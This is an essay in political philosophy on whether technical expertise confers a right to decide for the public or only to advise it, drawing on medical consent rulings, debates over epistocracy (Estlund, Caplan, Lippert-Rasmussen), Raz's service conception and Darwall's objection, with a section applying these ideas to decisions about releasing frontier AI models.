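# Expertise and Political Authority: Whether Technical Experts May Decide for the Public or Only Inform It

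## The difference between epistemic and political authority

Governments depend on people with specialised knowledge, such as epidemiologists, economists and engineers. Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether that knowledge entitles experts to decide for the public in the matters they understand best, or only to inform whoever does decide. The question is difficult partly because "authority" has two main senses, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expertise and the right to rule, and they are easy to confuse.

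The two senses of authority are easier to tell apart in medicine than in politics. A surgeon may know which operation gives a patient the best chance, and the patient may have no good reason to doubt it, but the surgeon is not allowed to operate until the patient agrees. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that an adult of sound mind may decide which of the available treatments to undergo, and that doctors must obtain her consent before they interfere with her body. In *A common law right to autonomy of treatment*, the barrister Nigel Poole (2016) summarised the ruling for surgeons as giving them a duty to advise and the patient the right to decide.

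The judges accepted that the medical profession should determine what risks an operation carries. But they called it a "non sequitur" to conclude that doctors alone should decide whether to discuss those risks, since a patient's choice of which risks to run may depend on things outside medicine. A small chance of a stiff hand matters more to a pianist than to most people, and a surgeon cannot learn how much more from surgical training. The court allowed doctors to proceed without this discussion when a patient needs urgent treatment and is unconscious, and to withhold a risk if hearing of it would seriously damage the patient's health. Neither exception applies merely because the doctor thinks the patient is about to choose badly.

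The surgeon's judgement gives the patient a reason to believe that this operation is the best one, but it does not oblige her to have it. Even if she is foolish to refuse, nobody may operate on her without her consent.

### Being believed and being obeyed

Epistemic authority is a standing that gives others good reason to believe what someone says on a subject. Philosophers also call it theoretical authority, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) illustrates it with a doctor's diagnosis. Political authority is a right to make decisions that place duties on others and to enforce those decisions. When a legislature sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, it creates duties for drivers rather than reporting a fact about roads. Drivers must keep to the limit and must not obstruct its enforcement.

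Epistemic and political authority differ in what happens when the speaker is mistaken. Once further tests refute a diagnosis, nobody has a reason to believe it. But if engineers prove that 60 miles an hour is just as safe as 55, drivers must still keep to a limit of 55 until the legislature changes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists accept that legitimate directives are content-independent, meaning that the duty to obey comes from who issued the directive and in what form, whatever the merits of its content.

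Heidi Hurd and some other philosophers reject this division. They think that the idea of a directive that creates duties is incoherent, and that a state can at most be a reliable guide to duties people already have. If so, law is a kind of expert testimony, and there is little difference between the authority to be believed and the authority to be obeyed. Speed limits are hard to explain on this view, because before the legislature chose 55 there was probably no duty to stay under that exact speed for it to report. A defender could reply that a posted limit is at least good evidence of how other people will drive. That seems true, but it does little to explain why the police may fine someone for speeding on an empty road.

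Legitimacy makes the exercise of political power permissible. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund uses taxes to distinguish it from authority. If a state's demand for tax has no tendency to morally oblige anyone to pay, the state lacks authority in that matter. If it is wrong for the state to jail people who refuse, jailing them is illegitimate. A state that lacks both authority and legitimacy could still collect the money, but it would have only power, which Estlund likens to a knife because people can use it rightly or wrongly.

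People often obey a government because they believe it has the right to command them. Philosophers call such a government a de facto authority whether or not the belief is correct, so de facto authority requires more than bare force but less than a genuine right to rule. Experts can be in a similar position. The Encyclopedia of Governance's *Authority* (2007) argues that writers on the "knowledge authority" of expert communities often confuse authority with an ability to get people to comply voluntarily. Someone who follows a scientist's recommendation because the scientist convinced her is acting on a belief, and she has no obligation to the scientist to keep following it if she changes her mind.

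Phrasing advice as an order does not give an adviser legitimate authority. In *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, Fabienne Peter (2019) considers a retirement savings adviser who phrases her recommendations as directives. The client should weigh what she says, but her change of tone adds nothing to the client's reasons and at best makes her a de facto authority. Advice draws attention to reasons people already have, whereas a legitimate command changes what they have to do.

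### Three positions on what expertise gives

As Estlund points out, a doctor's right to perform a procedure comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the doctor's expertise. Governments can't easily claim authority in the same way, because most people have never consented to the government that rules them. John Locke argued that people consent tacitly by staying in a country and enjoying its benefits. David Hume replied with the example of a man carried aboard a ship against his will. The man stays on board because the alternative is a stormy sea, and it would be odd to treat his staying as agreement to the captain's command. Hume's argument is not decisive, since people do sometimes bind themselves to avoid something terrible, as combatants do when they promise to lay down their arms. But it casts doubt on consent as the basis of most states' authority. Expertise is an obvious alternative,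 because political decisions can be matters of life and death and some people know more than others.

Estlund holds that expertise gives no right to decide. He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at identifying them, but he argues that knowing what should be done does not settle who should rule. He calls the inference from the one to the other the expert/boss fallacy. Stephen Darwall, whose work Peter discusses at length, goes further and regards expertise as the wrong kind of ground for authority.

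Peter herself defends a more permissive position, on which expertise can give a right to decide if two conditions are met. The first is that reliable expertise is available. The second is that the directive activates a reason for action that people already had, as a rule about which side of the road to drive on does for drivers who need to avoid each other. She shares some ground with Joseph Raz, for whom a legitimate authority helps people act on the reasons they already have. She doubts that politics often meets these conditions. On questions like climate change or abortion, the relevant facts and values are hard to track, so people can validly contest what the experts claim, and expertise then gives no authority to decide.

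On another view, experts get a right to decide only through a mandate, a revocable grant of decision power for a stated purpose from a body entitled to give it. Christensen, Holst and Molander (2022), in *Expertise, policy-making and democracy*, come close to this. They note that many countries have handed decisions over interest rates to independent central banks, and other decisions to semi-independent agencies, and they think modern democracies cannot do without expert bodies. But they start from the idea that free and equal citizens authorise collective decisions, and they conclude that citizens can delegate only so many big decisions before self-government suffers. On the mandate view, a central banker's knowledge is a good reason to appoint her, but her right to set the rate comes from the mandate.

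The mandate position adds to Estlund's more than it competes with it. Someone can deny that knowledge by itself confers any right to decide and still explain how a knowledgeable person may come to have that right. The main disagreement is with Peter. If Peter is right, a body whose members plainly know how to solve an urgent coordination problem could issue a binding directive even though nobody has appointed them. A defender of mandates would consider that directive very good advice, but not binding.

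Mandates are seldom purely technical. The European Central Bank's main objective is to keep prices stable, but Christensen and colleagues note that it also has discretion to define what price stability "for the common good" means. Giving experts the power to apply their expertise can easily also give them some power to decide what it is for.

### A finding about an AI model and a decision about its release

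The same question now arises for advanced artificial intelligence, and stating it requires a few terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, answer questions and carry out tasks across many subjects, whereas older systems might only have read X-rays or filtered spam. A developer is a company that trains and releases AI models. An evaluator is a person or body that tests models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and reports the results, and may work inside the developer, for a government or independently. Releasing or deploying a model means letting people outside the company use it. A deployment threshold is the level of ability or expected harm used to decide whether the developer may release a model.

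An evaluator might write both "this model gives novices substantial help with a dangerous task" and "this model may not be released" in the same report.

The statement about novices is a finding. An evaluator might support it by giving two groups of untrained people a harmless stand-in for the task, letting only one group use the model, and comparing how far each gets. Other specialists can criticise the design or repeat the test. If the evaluator is competent and honest, everyone else has good reason to believe the finding, including people who would much prefer it to be false.

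The statement about release is a decision, and the finding alone cannot support it. Christensen and colleagues make the general point that facts alone do not logically yield a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Here somebody has to judge how much additional danger is acceptable, what the public would lose without the model, and whether safeguards short of a ban would be enough. Somebody also has to have the right to impose the answer. The wording "may not be released" leaves out who is forbidding release, and its effect depends largely on who that is. If an outside evaluator with no further powers writes it, it is a recommendation. If a developer's chief executive writes it, she is deciding what her own company will do. If a regulator with statutory powers issues it, the developer comes under a legal duty, though whether that power is legitimate is a separate question.

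Findings and decisions are not perfectly separate. Calling help "substantial" is already a judgement about how much help is enough to matter. An evaluator must also decide how sure to be before reporting the finding, and a number of philosophers of science argue that this should depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. Christensen and colleagues take such arguments seriously but still think that policy-makers can make a lot of progress by separating factual questions from evaluative ones. That seems right here too, because two people can agree that a model gives substantial help to novices, using the same definition and evidence, and still disagree completely about whether the developer should release it.

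A deployment threshold is a rule, fixed in advance, that a developer may not release a model if tests show it gives novices a specified amount of help. Whoever adopted the threshold made most of the decision to stop a release, even if the evaluator whose test result triggered the rule can look like the person who made it. That decision was not purely technical, because not every part of a threshold is a technical matter.

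### Influence without a right to decide

This distinction matters in practice because experts without formal power usually do more than supply facts. They can put a problem on the agenda, shape how others conceive of it and define the available solutions, and politicians who have no clear view may easily go along. According to Christensen and colleagues, economists have pushed through changes in economic policy even though both politicians and interest groups initially had other priorities. This influence has limits. During the coronavirus pandemic, politicians in Norway and Denmark imposed stricter lockdowns than their epidemiologists recommended, and many other governments at times refused measures that experts called for. Departing from this advice was not disobedience, because the experts had no authority to give orders.

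Small changes of wording can affect what people choose. McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked people to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. People found surgery substantially more attractive when the researchers presented the outcomes as chances of living rather than chances of dying. The effect appeared among all three groups in the study, 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians, so medical training apparently did not prevent it. The choices were imagined, and the effect might be larger or smaller for real ones, but later experiments had similar results. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, describes one in which people who saw a chart of survival alone were less likely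 to prefer adding chemotherapy to hormonal therapy than people whose chart also showed deaths and their causes.

An adviser also has to decide which options to mention. In the UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the family of a man who had died of a cardiac arrest argued that his cardiologist should have told him about anti-inflammatory drugs as a possible treatment. The court disagreed. It gave the example of a doctor who knows of ten possible treatments and judges only four of them reasonable. If a responsible body of medical opinion supports ruling out the other six, the doctor need not mention them, and the patient chooses among the four (or no treatment, where that is reasonable). So a patient with a full legal right to decide still chooses from a list the doctor drew up. This is defensible, partly because a patient who had to hear about every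 conceivable treatment would be worse placed to choose, but it makes the value of the patient's right depend on which options the doctor includes.

The facts of *Montgomery* show how even a well-meaning adviser can abuse this position by withholding a fact, without overruling the person advised. Mrs Montgomery was diabetic, and women with her condition faced a risk of around 9 to 10 per cent that the baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth. Her doctor made a policy of not mentioning this risk because she thought most women who heard of it would ask for a caesarean section, which she believed was against their interests. Mrs Montgomery gave birth vaginally and her baby was injured. The UK Supreme Court concluded that she would probably have chosen a caesarean if she had been told of the risk.

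An AI evaluator could do the same by omitting a test result for fear that officials would overreact, or by offering them only immediate release or a month's delay when they might have wanted to consider no release at all. Forbidding evaluators to frame results would not work, since every report has to choose an order and wording. The two medical rulings suggest a more workable division. Professional opinion sets the standard for which treatments are reasonable, but doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant, or that the doctor should realise this particular patient would. For AI, other specialists would judge whether an evaluator's tests were sound, while the concerns of the people a release would affect would help determine which results the evaluator must report.

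## The argument from knowing best to a right to rule

If advisers already have this much influence over decisions, it might seem more honest to let them decide openly. The oldest argument for doing so is that they would decide better than anyone else. Estlund uses the term "epistocracy", from the Greek word for knowledge, for a political system that gives more power to those who know more. He rejects it, but he finds many of the usual objections weak and makes the case for it as strong as he can before saying where it fails.

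Trejo-Mathys, in *Authority, Legitimacy and Epistemic Accounts of Democratic Law*, lists the three claims that make up the argument in Estlund's *Democratic Authority*:

- Truth: there are correct standards for judging political decisions, and they do not depend on the procedure that produced the decision.
- Knowledge: a relatively small number of people know these standards better than others do.
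- Authority: their knowing better is a warrant for their having political authority over others.

The truth claim is modest. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) says that by moral truth he means only that if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust. Anyone who thinks some laws are unjust already accepts this.

The knowledge claim is also hard to deny, since nearly everyone can think of people whose political judgement is terrible. It is compatible with human equality, because everyone's interests can matter equally even if some people judge better than others. Estlund's *Making truth safe for democracy* gives the example of *Federalist* No. 78, an essay supporting the US Constitution, which defended unlimited terms for senior judges because very few people have both the knowledge and the integrity for the job. Its author is unlikely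 to have disputed that all men are created equal.

Estlund also sets aside the most common worry about rule by experts, that they would abuse their power, and assumes that the people who know best would do what they thought best for everyone. This assumption is generous to epistocracy, since it removes what many readers will consider the main problem. If epistocracy would be wrong even with honest experts, no safeguard against corruption could justify it.

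### Plato's philosophers and Mill's extra votes

Nobody would put a difficult medical decision to a vote of people who know no medicine, and Plato took a similar view of politics. In the *Republic*, he concluded that philosophers should rule because he thought most people lack the wisdom that politics needs, cannot acquire it, and are easily swayed by manipulative leaders. According to Estlund, Socrates agreed that the wise have a special claim to rule but avoided Plato's conclusion by denying that anyone was wise enough, which amounts to rejecting the knowledge claim in the argument above.

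Aristotle had a more practical objection, which Estlund's *Why Not Epistocracy* explains with a standardised test. The best student in a class would score lower alone than the best several students working together, even though the group's average ability is lower than the best student's. So even if a few people are individually wisest, they may not govern best by themselves. Aristotle admitted an exception for someone so much wiser than everyone else that consulting the others would only do harm.

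The objection works against rule by a small elite, but it does not show that everyone should have an equal vote. Everyone could join the discussion, with only the wise voting afterwards, or everyone could vote, with some votes counting for more.

John Stuart Mill proposed in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that every citizen have at least one vote and the better educated have several. He wanted to stop the largest class, which was also the least educated, from controlling politics without having to persuade anyone else. He also thought that political institutions should recognise that some opinions are worth more than others. *Rejecting Mill on Plural Votes* (2013) explains that he limited the extra votes so that the educated could protect themselves from laws made in the interest of the uneducated, but could not pass laws in the interest of their own class.

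Estlund considers this the most formidable version of epistocracy. It keeps Aristotle's many voices and gives some weight to Plato's wise few. It also replaces wisdom with education, which officials can check without the endless argument that judging wisdom would cause.

### Caplan's case for economists

The economist Bryan Caplan has made a modern case from survey data. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), a Cato Unbound essay that previewed his book of the same name, he argued that voters' errors mostly run in the same direction, so they add up. He was answering a common defence of democracy, which holds that even if voters are ignorant, their errors cancel out. On this view, if some voters overestimate the benefits of immigration and others underestimate them, the average voter is about right.

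Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, which collects Caplan's essay and the replies to it, cites a survey in which 41 per cent of Americans thought foreign aid was one of the two biggest areas of the federal budget, while only 14 per cent named Social Security. For questions too complex to look up, Caplan compared the public's answers with those of professional economists. Asked why the economy was not doing better, 47 per cent of non-economists called "too many immigrants" a major reason, while 80 per cent of economists said it was not a reason at all.

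Economists are also richer and more secure in their jobs than most people, so their beliefs might be self-serving. Caplan tried to rule this out by adjusting for income, income growth, job security, gender and race, but the gap between economists and the public narrowed only mildly. Adjusting for party and ideology widened it slightly, because the typical economist was a moderate Democrat. He explains the public's errors by arguing that a false belief about politics does almost no harm to the person who holds it. Being wrong about immigration, for example, affects a person's own life far less than underestimating the dangers of drink, which may ruin it.

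Caplan's preferred remedy was to leave more to markets and less to voters. But he also suggested letting the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, strike down laws as "uneconomical", and giving graduates an extra vote, as Britain did until 1949. He pointed out that the public had already largely handed monetary policy to economists.

Two of Caplan's critics attacked the knowledge claim, or at least his way of measuring knowledge. The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman, who shared Caplan's enthusiasm for markets, argued that a degree certifies only that someone has absorbed what their teachers believed. Caplan would not defer to economists trained in the Soviet Union, and by his own standards American economics was a "disaster area" from the 1930s to the 1970s. This is a strong objection to giving economists a permanent veto but a weaker one to listening to them, since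 their agreement about tariffs is still better evidence than the agreement of people who have never studied the subject.

Estlund objected that Caplan's survey covered only part of what a ruler has to know. If survey answers can measure competence to vote, he wrote, the test should also include questions about when it is right to risk American lives in a war overseas, or how much liberty to give up to protect the traditional family. Economists would probably do better than most people on the factual questions, but it is far from obvious that they would on the whole test. Caplan answered that educated people have long been more tolerant than others, and that equal rights for non-whites would probably have come years earlier if it had been up to them. He may be right, but this is evidence about only one moral question, judged in hindsight.

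### The expert/boss fallacy

Estlund was willing to suppose that economists would govern better than voters, and that his own "morally wise mother" would govern better than the economists. His central objection to the expert/boss fallacy was that governing better does not settle who should rule. In Cato Unbound he put this as a question: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

The argument needs a further principle to connect knowledge with power. Estlund considered the simplest one, that whoever knows best what should be done may make the laws and enforce them. If that were correct, whether Catholics had a right to rule everyone else would depend only on whether Catholicism was true. An atheist could object that the Church's doctrines were mistaken, but not that he had never accepted its authority. Most people, including most Catholics, would presumably find this absurd, and the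 argument is no better when it is made for economists.

Caplan was not persuaded. He thought "because I know best" was a better answer than "because there are more of us". He also argued that majorities are bosses too. A majority that votes for a tariff orders every consumer to pay higher prices, and economists who vetoed the tariff would be protecting consumers from that order. Estlund agreed that majorities give orders and that their power also needs a justification. He denied only that knowing best could justify such power.

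Jason Brennan has since defended Caplan's side in a way that avoids the fallacy. As Caplan reports in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan thinks that uninformed and irrational citizens should not be allowed to vote, and that epistocracy is at least less unjust than universal suffrage. On this view, people can lose their claim to a share of power by being incompetent, though nobody gains a right to rule by knowing more. This explains why some people should not rule, but not why the remaining voters may command the people they have excluded. If the answer is that the remaining voters are competent, Brennan is again inferring a right to rule from knowing best. He could say instead that somebody has to govern and the competent are the least bad candidates, but then he has to compare real institutions, and knowledge is only one of the things that would count.

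### Acceptable to whom?

Estlund replaces the principle he rejects with one adapted from the philosopher John Rawls, that a justification for ruling over people must be acceptable to all qualified points of view. A point of view is qualified if an objection based on it is enough to defeat a proposed justification. Objections from someone who thinks his own race should rule the others do not count, nor does the objection that an arrangement doesn't make the objector king. But a mistaken view can still be qualified. Even if the pope communicates directly with God, an atheist can doubt it without being crazy or vicious, so the pope's wisdom cannot justify coercing the atheist.

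Estlund thinks that no one's claim to superior political wisdom will pass this test, because some qualified point of view will always have grounds to doubt it. In his earlier essay he illustrated the problem by comparing political experts to car mechanics. Someone who knows nothing about engines can still find out which of two mechanics is better by seeing whether the car runs smoothly afterwards. In politics, people disagree about what counts as a good result. Some want lower taxes and lighter punishments and others want the reverse, so non-experts have no agreed result by which to recognise the experts.

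Caplan suspected that the test was circular, since a requirement of general acceptability sounds like a vote. Estlund's reply seems to answer that charge. He said the test depends on whether a qualified objection to an arrangement is possible, not on how many people approve of it or whether anyone has actually approved it. He even conceded that the economists' wisdom would justify their rule, within limits, if it were acceptable to every qualified point of view.

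It does not answer Caplan's other question of how wrong people can be before their views stop counting. Caplan regarded the average American's economic opinions as "at least moderately crazy and vicious". Estlund offers no general account of which views are qualified, and in *Why Not Epistocracy* he says he is assuming, rather than arguing, that people can reasonably reject an alleged expert. Judgments about which views are disqualified have also changed over time. Trejo-Mathys recalls a reviewer who responded to Mary Wollstonecraft's arguments for women's suffrage by saying that people would soon be demanding votes for their dogs. That reviewer regarded her view as disqualified, and it took a long political struggle to change such people's minds.

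Democracy has to pass the same test. Estlund claims that it does better than chance and does not require anyone to accept that some citizens are wiser than others, but he does not claim that it is the most accurate way to make decisions. He compares it to trial by jury. Within limits, a jailer must not free a convicted prisoner just because he privately thinks the jury got it wrong. The verdict has this force partly because trials tend to find the truth, and a coin toss would not have the same force even though it is perfectly fair.

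### Hidden biases among the educated

Mill's proposal is a hard case for the acceptability requirement, because it would be odd to deny that education improves political judgement. Estlund grants that a well-educated population will tend to rule more wisely, other things being equal. But he denies that giving educated people more votes must therefore improve a population's decisions. His reason, which he calls the demographic objection, is that the people who get an education may differ from everyone else in other ways, and those differences may do more harm than the education does good.

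In the American South, officials once used literacy tests that kept many poor black citizens from voting. Literacy helps people vote well, but the electorate lost the knowledge and experience of the people the tests excluded.

A defender of Mill could correct for this by choosing, from among the educated, a group with the same mix of races, classes and genders as the whole population. If the group then has too few members of some religion, the defender can correct for that too. Estlund thinks some biases can't be corrected for in this way. The group might contain unusually many racists, perhaps without any practical survey being able to detect it. Or it might have a trait that nobody has thought to look for. For example, he suggests, the highly educated might be more sexually frustrated than other people, and might govern with an irrational puritanism as a result. He doesn't claim that this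 is true, only that, given the history of privileged groups who thought themselves fit to rule, it is not unreasonable to suspect some such hidden bias, and that under the acceptability requirement a reasonable suspicion is enough.

That makes the objection powerful, perhaps too powerful, because no amount of evidence could fully answer a suspicion about a trait that nobody has identified. Estlund admits that the objection also defeats arguments he might have welcomed, such as that victims of injustice should have a greater say because they understand injustice best. He also notes that denying children the vote, which he is inclined to defend, often rests on the same kind of comparison of who knows better.

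Other writers have tried to strengthen the objection or limit it. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, generalize it, arguing that a procedure that picks voters for their observed competence will often produce a biased electorate. *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed* argues instead that some forms of epistocracy escape the objection altogether. The disagreement is at least partly about facts, and the answer seems unlikely to be the same for every scheme.

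### Lippert-Rasmussen on milder forms of epistocracy

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen agrees with Estlund that greater expertise does not necessarily warrant greater authority. But in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), he argues that the acceptability requirement fails to rule out many forms of epistocracy.

He points out that epistocracy need not mean rule by a tiny elite. Judges' votes might count for more in a referendum on criminal justice, and teachers' votes in one on schools. Everyone's vote might then count for more on some questions and less on others. Calling this despotism would be an exaggeration.

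Lippert-Rasmussen's most damaging argument concerns the suspicion of hidden bias. Even if nobody can rule out an unknown flaw in the educated minority, nobody can rule out one in the whole population either, and majorities have turned out to be prejudiced in the past. The voting system has to be either equal or unequal, so an objection that applies to both cannot be a reason for choosing one of them. He concludes that such an objection should not count as qualified.

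Estlund has a partial reply. A defender of extra votes has to claim that some citizens are wiser than others, whereas a defender of equal votes need only claim that people reasoning together do better than chance. But this reply works only if unequal power needs a special justification and equal power does not. Many people would accept that on grounds of fairness, but in *Why Not Epistocracy* Estlund says that he does not aim to defend equal voting, and he calls it a questionable ideal. So Lippert-Rasmussen's argument shows that Estlund has to rely partly on fairness. It also largely succeeds against suspicions with no evidence behind them, though it does not affect objections to biases that people have good reason to suspect.

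Lippert-Rasmussen also imagines a country where nearly everyone is a Nazi. Estlund treats Nazi views as disqualified, so he cannot use the Nazis' objections to argue against rule by a few decent people. The requirement therefore permits epistocracy in some possible cases. This is little help to epistocrats elsewhere, who would have to show that their fellow citizens' views are as unacceptable as Nazism.

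Lippert-Rasmussen's own reason for resisting the authority claim is that experts and the public may not have the same options. A panel of epidemiologists might design the best possible lockdown and find that people ignore it, while a slightly worse one that people helped choose might work. In that case it would be better for the experts not to decide, even though everyone admits they know more. But where people would comply with the experts just as readily, the argument gives no reason to keep the experts from ruling.

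### The Habermasian reply

Followers of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas reject epistocracy at an earlier step in the argument. They accept that there are standards for judging political decisions but deny that a few people know those standards better than everyone else. Estlund accused Habermas of "political nihilism", the view that no such standards exist. Trejo-Mathys shows fairly convincingly that this was a misreading. Habermas wrote that a legal order can be legitimate only if it does not contradict basic moral principles, a standard that a properly conducted vote can fail to meet.

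Trejo-Mathys uses a comparison with nuclear physics to argue that one can accept the truth claim and deny the knowledge claim, even though, if there are right answers, somebody is presumably closer to them. An ordinary citizen who is asked about nuclear physics will say to ask the physicists. Society has divided up the work, and what it knows about nuclear physics is what its physicists know. Citizens have no similar group to which they refer each other on what laws would be just.

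Habermas's theory also offers an explanation of why there could not be one. He holds that a moral norm is valid when everyone concerned could freely accept how its general observance would affect their interests and values. They have to argue it through with each other to find out whether they could, because only they can say what is at stake for them, and they may change their minds about it in the process. An expert working out the answer alone would lack some of the evidence.

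This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could be an expert on justice as people are on physics, but it doesn't show that everyone's political judgement is equally good. Part of Trejo-Mathys's case, taken from Estlund, is that any education in political morality could reasonably be suspected of bias. But such suspicions show only that other people could reasonably refuse to recognise the experts, not that there are none. The rest of the case depends on Habermas's account of morality, which is at least as controversial as the epistocratic argument it is meant to defeat. Estlund's strategy requires less, since it works even if some people are wiser than others.

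### Should AI researchers decide on release?

People sometimes argue that AI researchers understand frontier models best, so they should decide which ones a developer may release. This is the narrow kind of epistocracy that Lippert-Rasmussen describes, since someone could believe it without thinking that AI researchers should decide anything else.

We can safely grant that some decisions about releasing a model are better than others, and that researchers know more than most people about how a model works and what it can do. Concluding that researchers may therefore decide for everyone requires two further claims. The first is that whoever understands the model best also knows best whether to release it, and the second is that knowing best gives them the right to decide for everyone.

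Whether understanding the model qualifies someone to decide on its release is doubtful for the same reason that Estlund doubted Caplan's survey. Researchers would do well on questions about the model's abilities, but a release decision also depends on other things. The demographic objection applies too. The people who know a model best are usually the people who built it, and their careers and money may depend on its success. Choosing researchers with no such stake would help, much as Caplan's statistical adjustments did, but people who go into AI research might still be more excited about the technology than everyone else, or more frightened of it.

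Even so, the argument depends more on the step from knowing best to having a right to decide. Suppose a panel of researchers knew best on the moral questions as well as the technical ones. Ignoring their recommendation would be foolish. But if a legislature had appointed a different panel to decide, the wiser panel could not overrule it just by being wiser, any more than a better-informed onlooker can overrule a jury. Someone who thinks expertise can create a duty to obey will dispute this example, and Raz and Peter offer more careful ways of connecting expertise to that duty than the bare claim to know best.

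Estlund's requirement still allows researchers' knowledge to play a large part in the decision. A well-tested finding that a model can help a novice with a dangerous task might be acceptable to every qualified point of view, as findings in nuclear physics are, but a claim that the public should put up with the resulting danger would not be.

A defender of the researchers could use Brennan's approach and argue that the public is too badly informed to decide. That might be a good argument against holding a referendum on every new model, but it does not show that researchers should decide instead of legislators, regulators or courts.

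Caplan defended the economists' veto as a way to stop a majority from harming everyone else. By the same reasoning, researchers would have a better case for blocking a dangerous release than for approving one, because approval exposes people to a risk they did not choose. The case for blocking is still incomplete, because it may also deprive people of a medical or scientific benefit, and researchers have no special knowledge of how much risk other people would accept to get it.

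## When following experts could be a duty

Estlund's objection works against people who claim a right to rule only because they know best. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers experts a better argument. He argues that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on their own reasons better than judging for themselves would. This argument relies on experts' knowledge helping the people who obey them, so it doesn't have to assume that wise people deserve power.

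Peter adapts an example from Estlund that makes it plausible that following experts could be a duty. During an emergency on a plane, a flight attendant tells the passengers how to get out. Every passenger has a reason to leave quickly and a duty not to block anyone else. They will do both better by following the attendant than by looking for exits on their own. A passenger who ignores the attendant and pushes towards another door is being foolish, but he also seems to be doing something wrong, even if he never agreed to take orders from the crew.

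### Raz's service conception

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another person's. He answers that a legitimate authority serves the people under it, a view he calls the service conception. Its central claim, the normal justification thesis, describes the usual way to show that someone has authority over a person. This is to show that she would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by accepting his directives as binding than by trying to act on those reasons directly. These reasons need not depend on what she wants. A passenger has a reason not to trample other passengers even if he doesn't care about them.

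A person who accepts a directive as binding lets it replace some of the reasons they would otherwise weigh, rather than just adding it to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) gives the example of a teacher who sets homework and expects her say-so to be a reason for the students to do it. Raz calls such a reason pre-emptive. A passenger who treated the flight attendant's instruction as one more consideration, and overrode it whenever another exit looked closer, would make the mistakes that following the attendant was supposed to prevent.

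Raz holds that even a legitimate authority cannot order people to do just anything. He limits the thesis to cases where acting on the right reasons matters more than deciding for oneself. Choosing a partner is an exception, so a matchmaker has no right to give her client orders, even if she would choose better than he would.

Peter thinks Raz's view requires an authority either to have expertise or to defer to someone who has it. If the attendant panicked and yelled random instructions that happened to help the passengers escape, he would still be only a lucky de facto authority.

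The service conception therefore seems to allow experts some authority without committing the expert/boss fallacy. Suppose that shopkeepers have a duty not to infect their customers, and that an epidemiologist judges infection risks much better than they do. If they would fulfil that duty more reliably by following her instructions than by using their own judgement, she appears to have authority over them in this matter. She would have no such authority over a colleague who judges the risks just as well, or over anyone on the subject of taxes.

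### Darwall's objection

Stephen Darwall (2011) objects in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that Raz has confused a reason to comply with a right to demand compliance. He argues that the normal justification thesis supplies "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. Similarly, a man who spends too freely might save more if he behaved as though he owed his sister a thousand pounds. That is a good reason to behave that way, but he doesn't owe her the money, and she can't demand it.

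Darwall's main example is the retirement adviser, whom Peter also discusses. As McBride (2011) explains in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, Darwall supposes that the client would do better by treating the adviser as someone who can tell him what to do than by merely taking her advice seriously. This seems to pass Raz's test. Yet if the client spends his savings on a boat, he has not wronged the adviser, and she has no standing to hold him accountable.

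Darwall thinks such standing has to come from relationships in which people are accountable to each other. In his view, everyone starts with the same basic authority to make claims on everyone else, just by being a person. Any further authority that some people have over others needs a justification that starts from this equality, such as one that nobody could reasonably reject. This allows for some hierarchy. For example, an elected government may give orders, because elections turn citizens' accountability to each other into an institution.

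Raz agreed that the adviser has no authority but denied that his thesis implied otherwise. He argued that once she has named the best pension fund and the client believes her, the client knows which fund to choose as well as she does, so the thesis no longer applies. McBride points out that this reply also assumes that the client must be able to know that the adviser knows better.

The reply saves the thesis but greatly limits what it can justify. If believing an expert is enough to remove her advantage, expertise alone will rarely give anyone authority over people who are willing to listen. Raz accepted that expertise matters to authority only when combined with something else, such as a need for coordination or for someone to draw a precise line where the reasons leave it vague, which is much less than epistocrats want. An epidemiologist who could persuade the shopkeepers would be an adviser,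 and she would become an authority only if, for instance, they also needed to act together.

### Peter's defence of Raz, and its limit

Peter accepts Darwall's distinction between advice and authority but thinks he is wrong to exclude expertise as a basis for authority. On her reading, he assumes that people can hold themselves accountable for their actions but not for their beliefs. She disagrees, because someone who ignores readily available evidence can accept that they deserve blame for what they believe. Some beliefs are about what one ought to do. A minister who should have realised that he ought to close a contaminated well is to blame for leaving it open because of what he should have known.

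This shows that knowledge can make people accountable, but it is less clear that it makes them accountable to experts. The people who drank from the well have a complaint against the minister, but the chemist who warned him may have no more of a complaint than any other citizen. Peter's argument therefore does not fully answer Darwall's question about who may demand compliance.

Peter does explain how a directive can do more than advice, using a distinction from the philosopher David Enoch. Reminding someone that it is his grandmother's birthday points out a reason he already had to call her. But a pedestrian who steps onto a crossing gives an approaching driver a reason to stop now, because the driver already had a reason to stop if anyone started to cross. She argues that a directive can work like the pedestrian's step. For example, drivers have a reason to keep to the same side of the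 road as each other, but this favours neither side until someone they are likely to follow picks one.

Choosing a side of the road requires very little expertise, though, because either side would do. A traffic engineer has no better claim to choose than a popular radio presenter. The plane example supports Peter's view better, because the passengers need to move together and also need someone who knows which exits are safe. Such cases tend to be emergencies in which everyone shares an aim.

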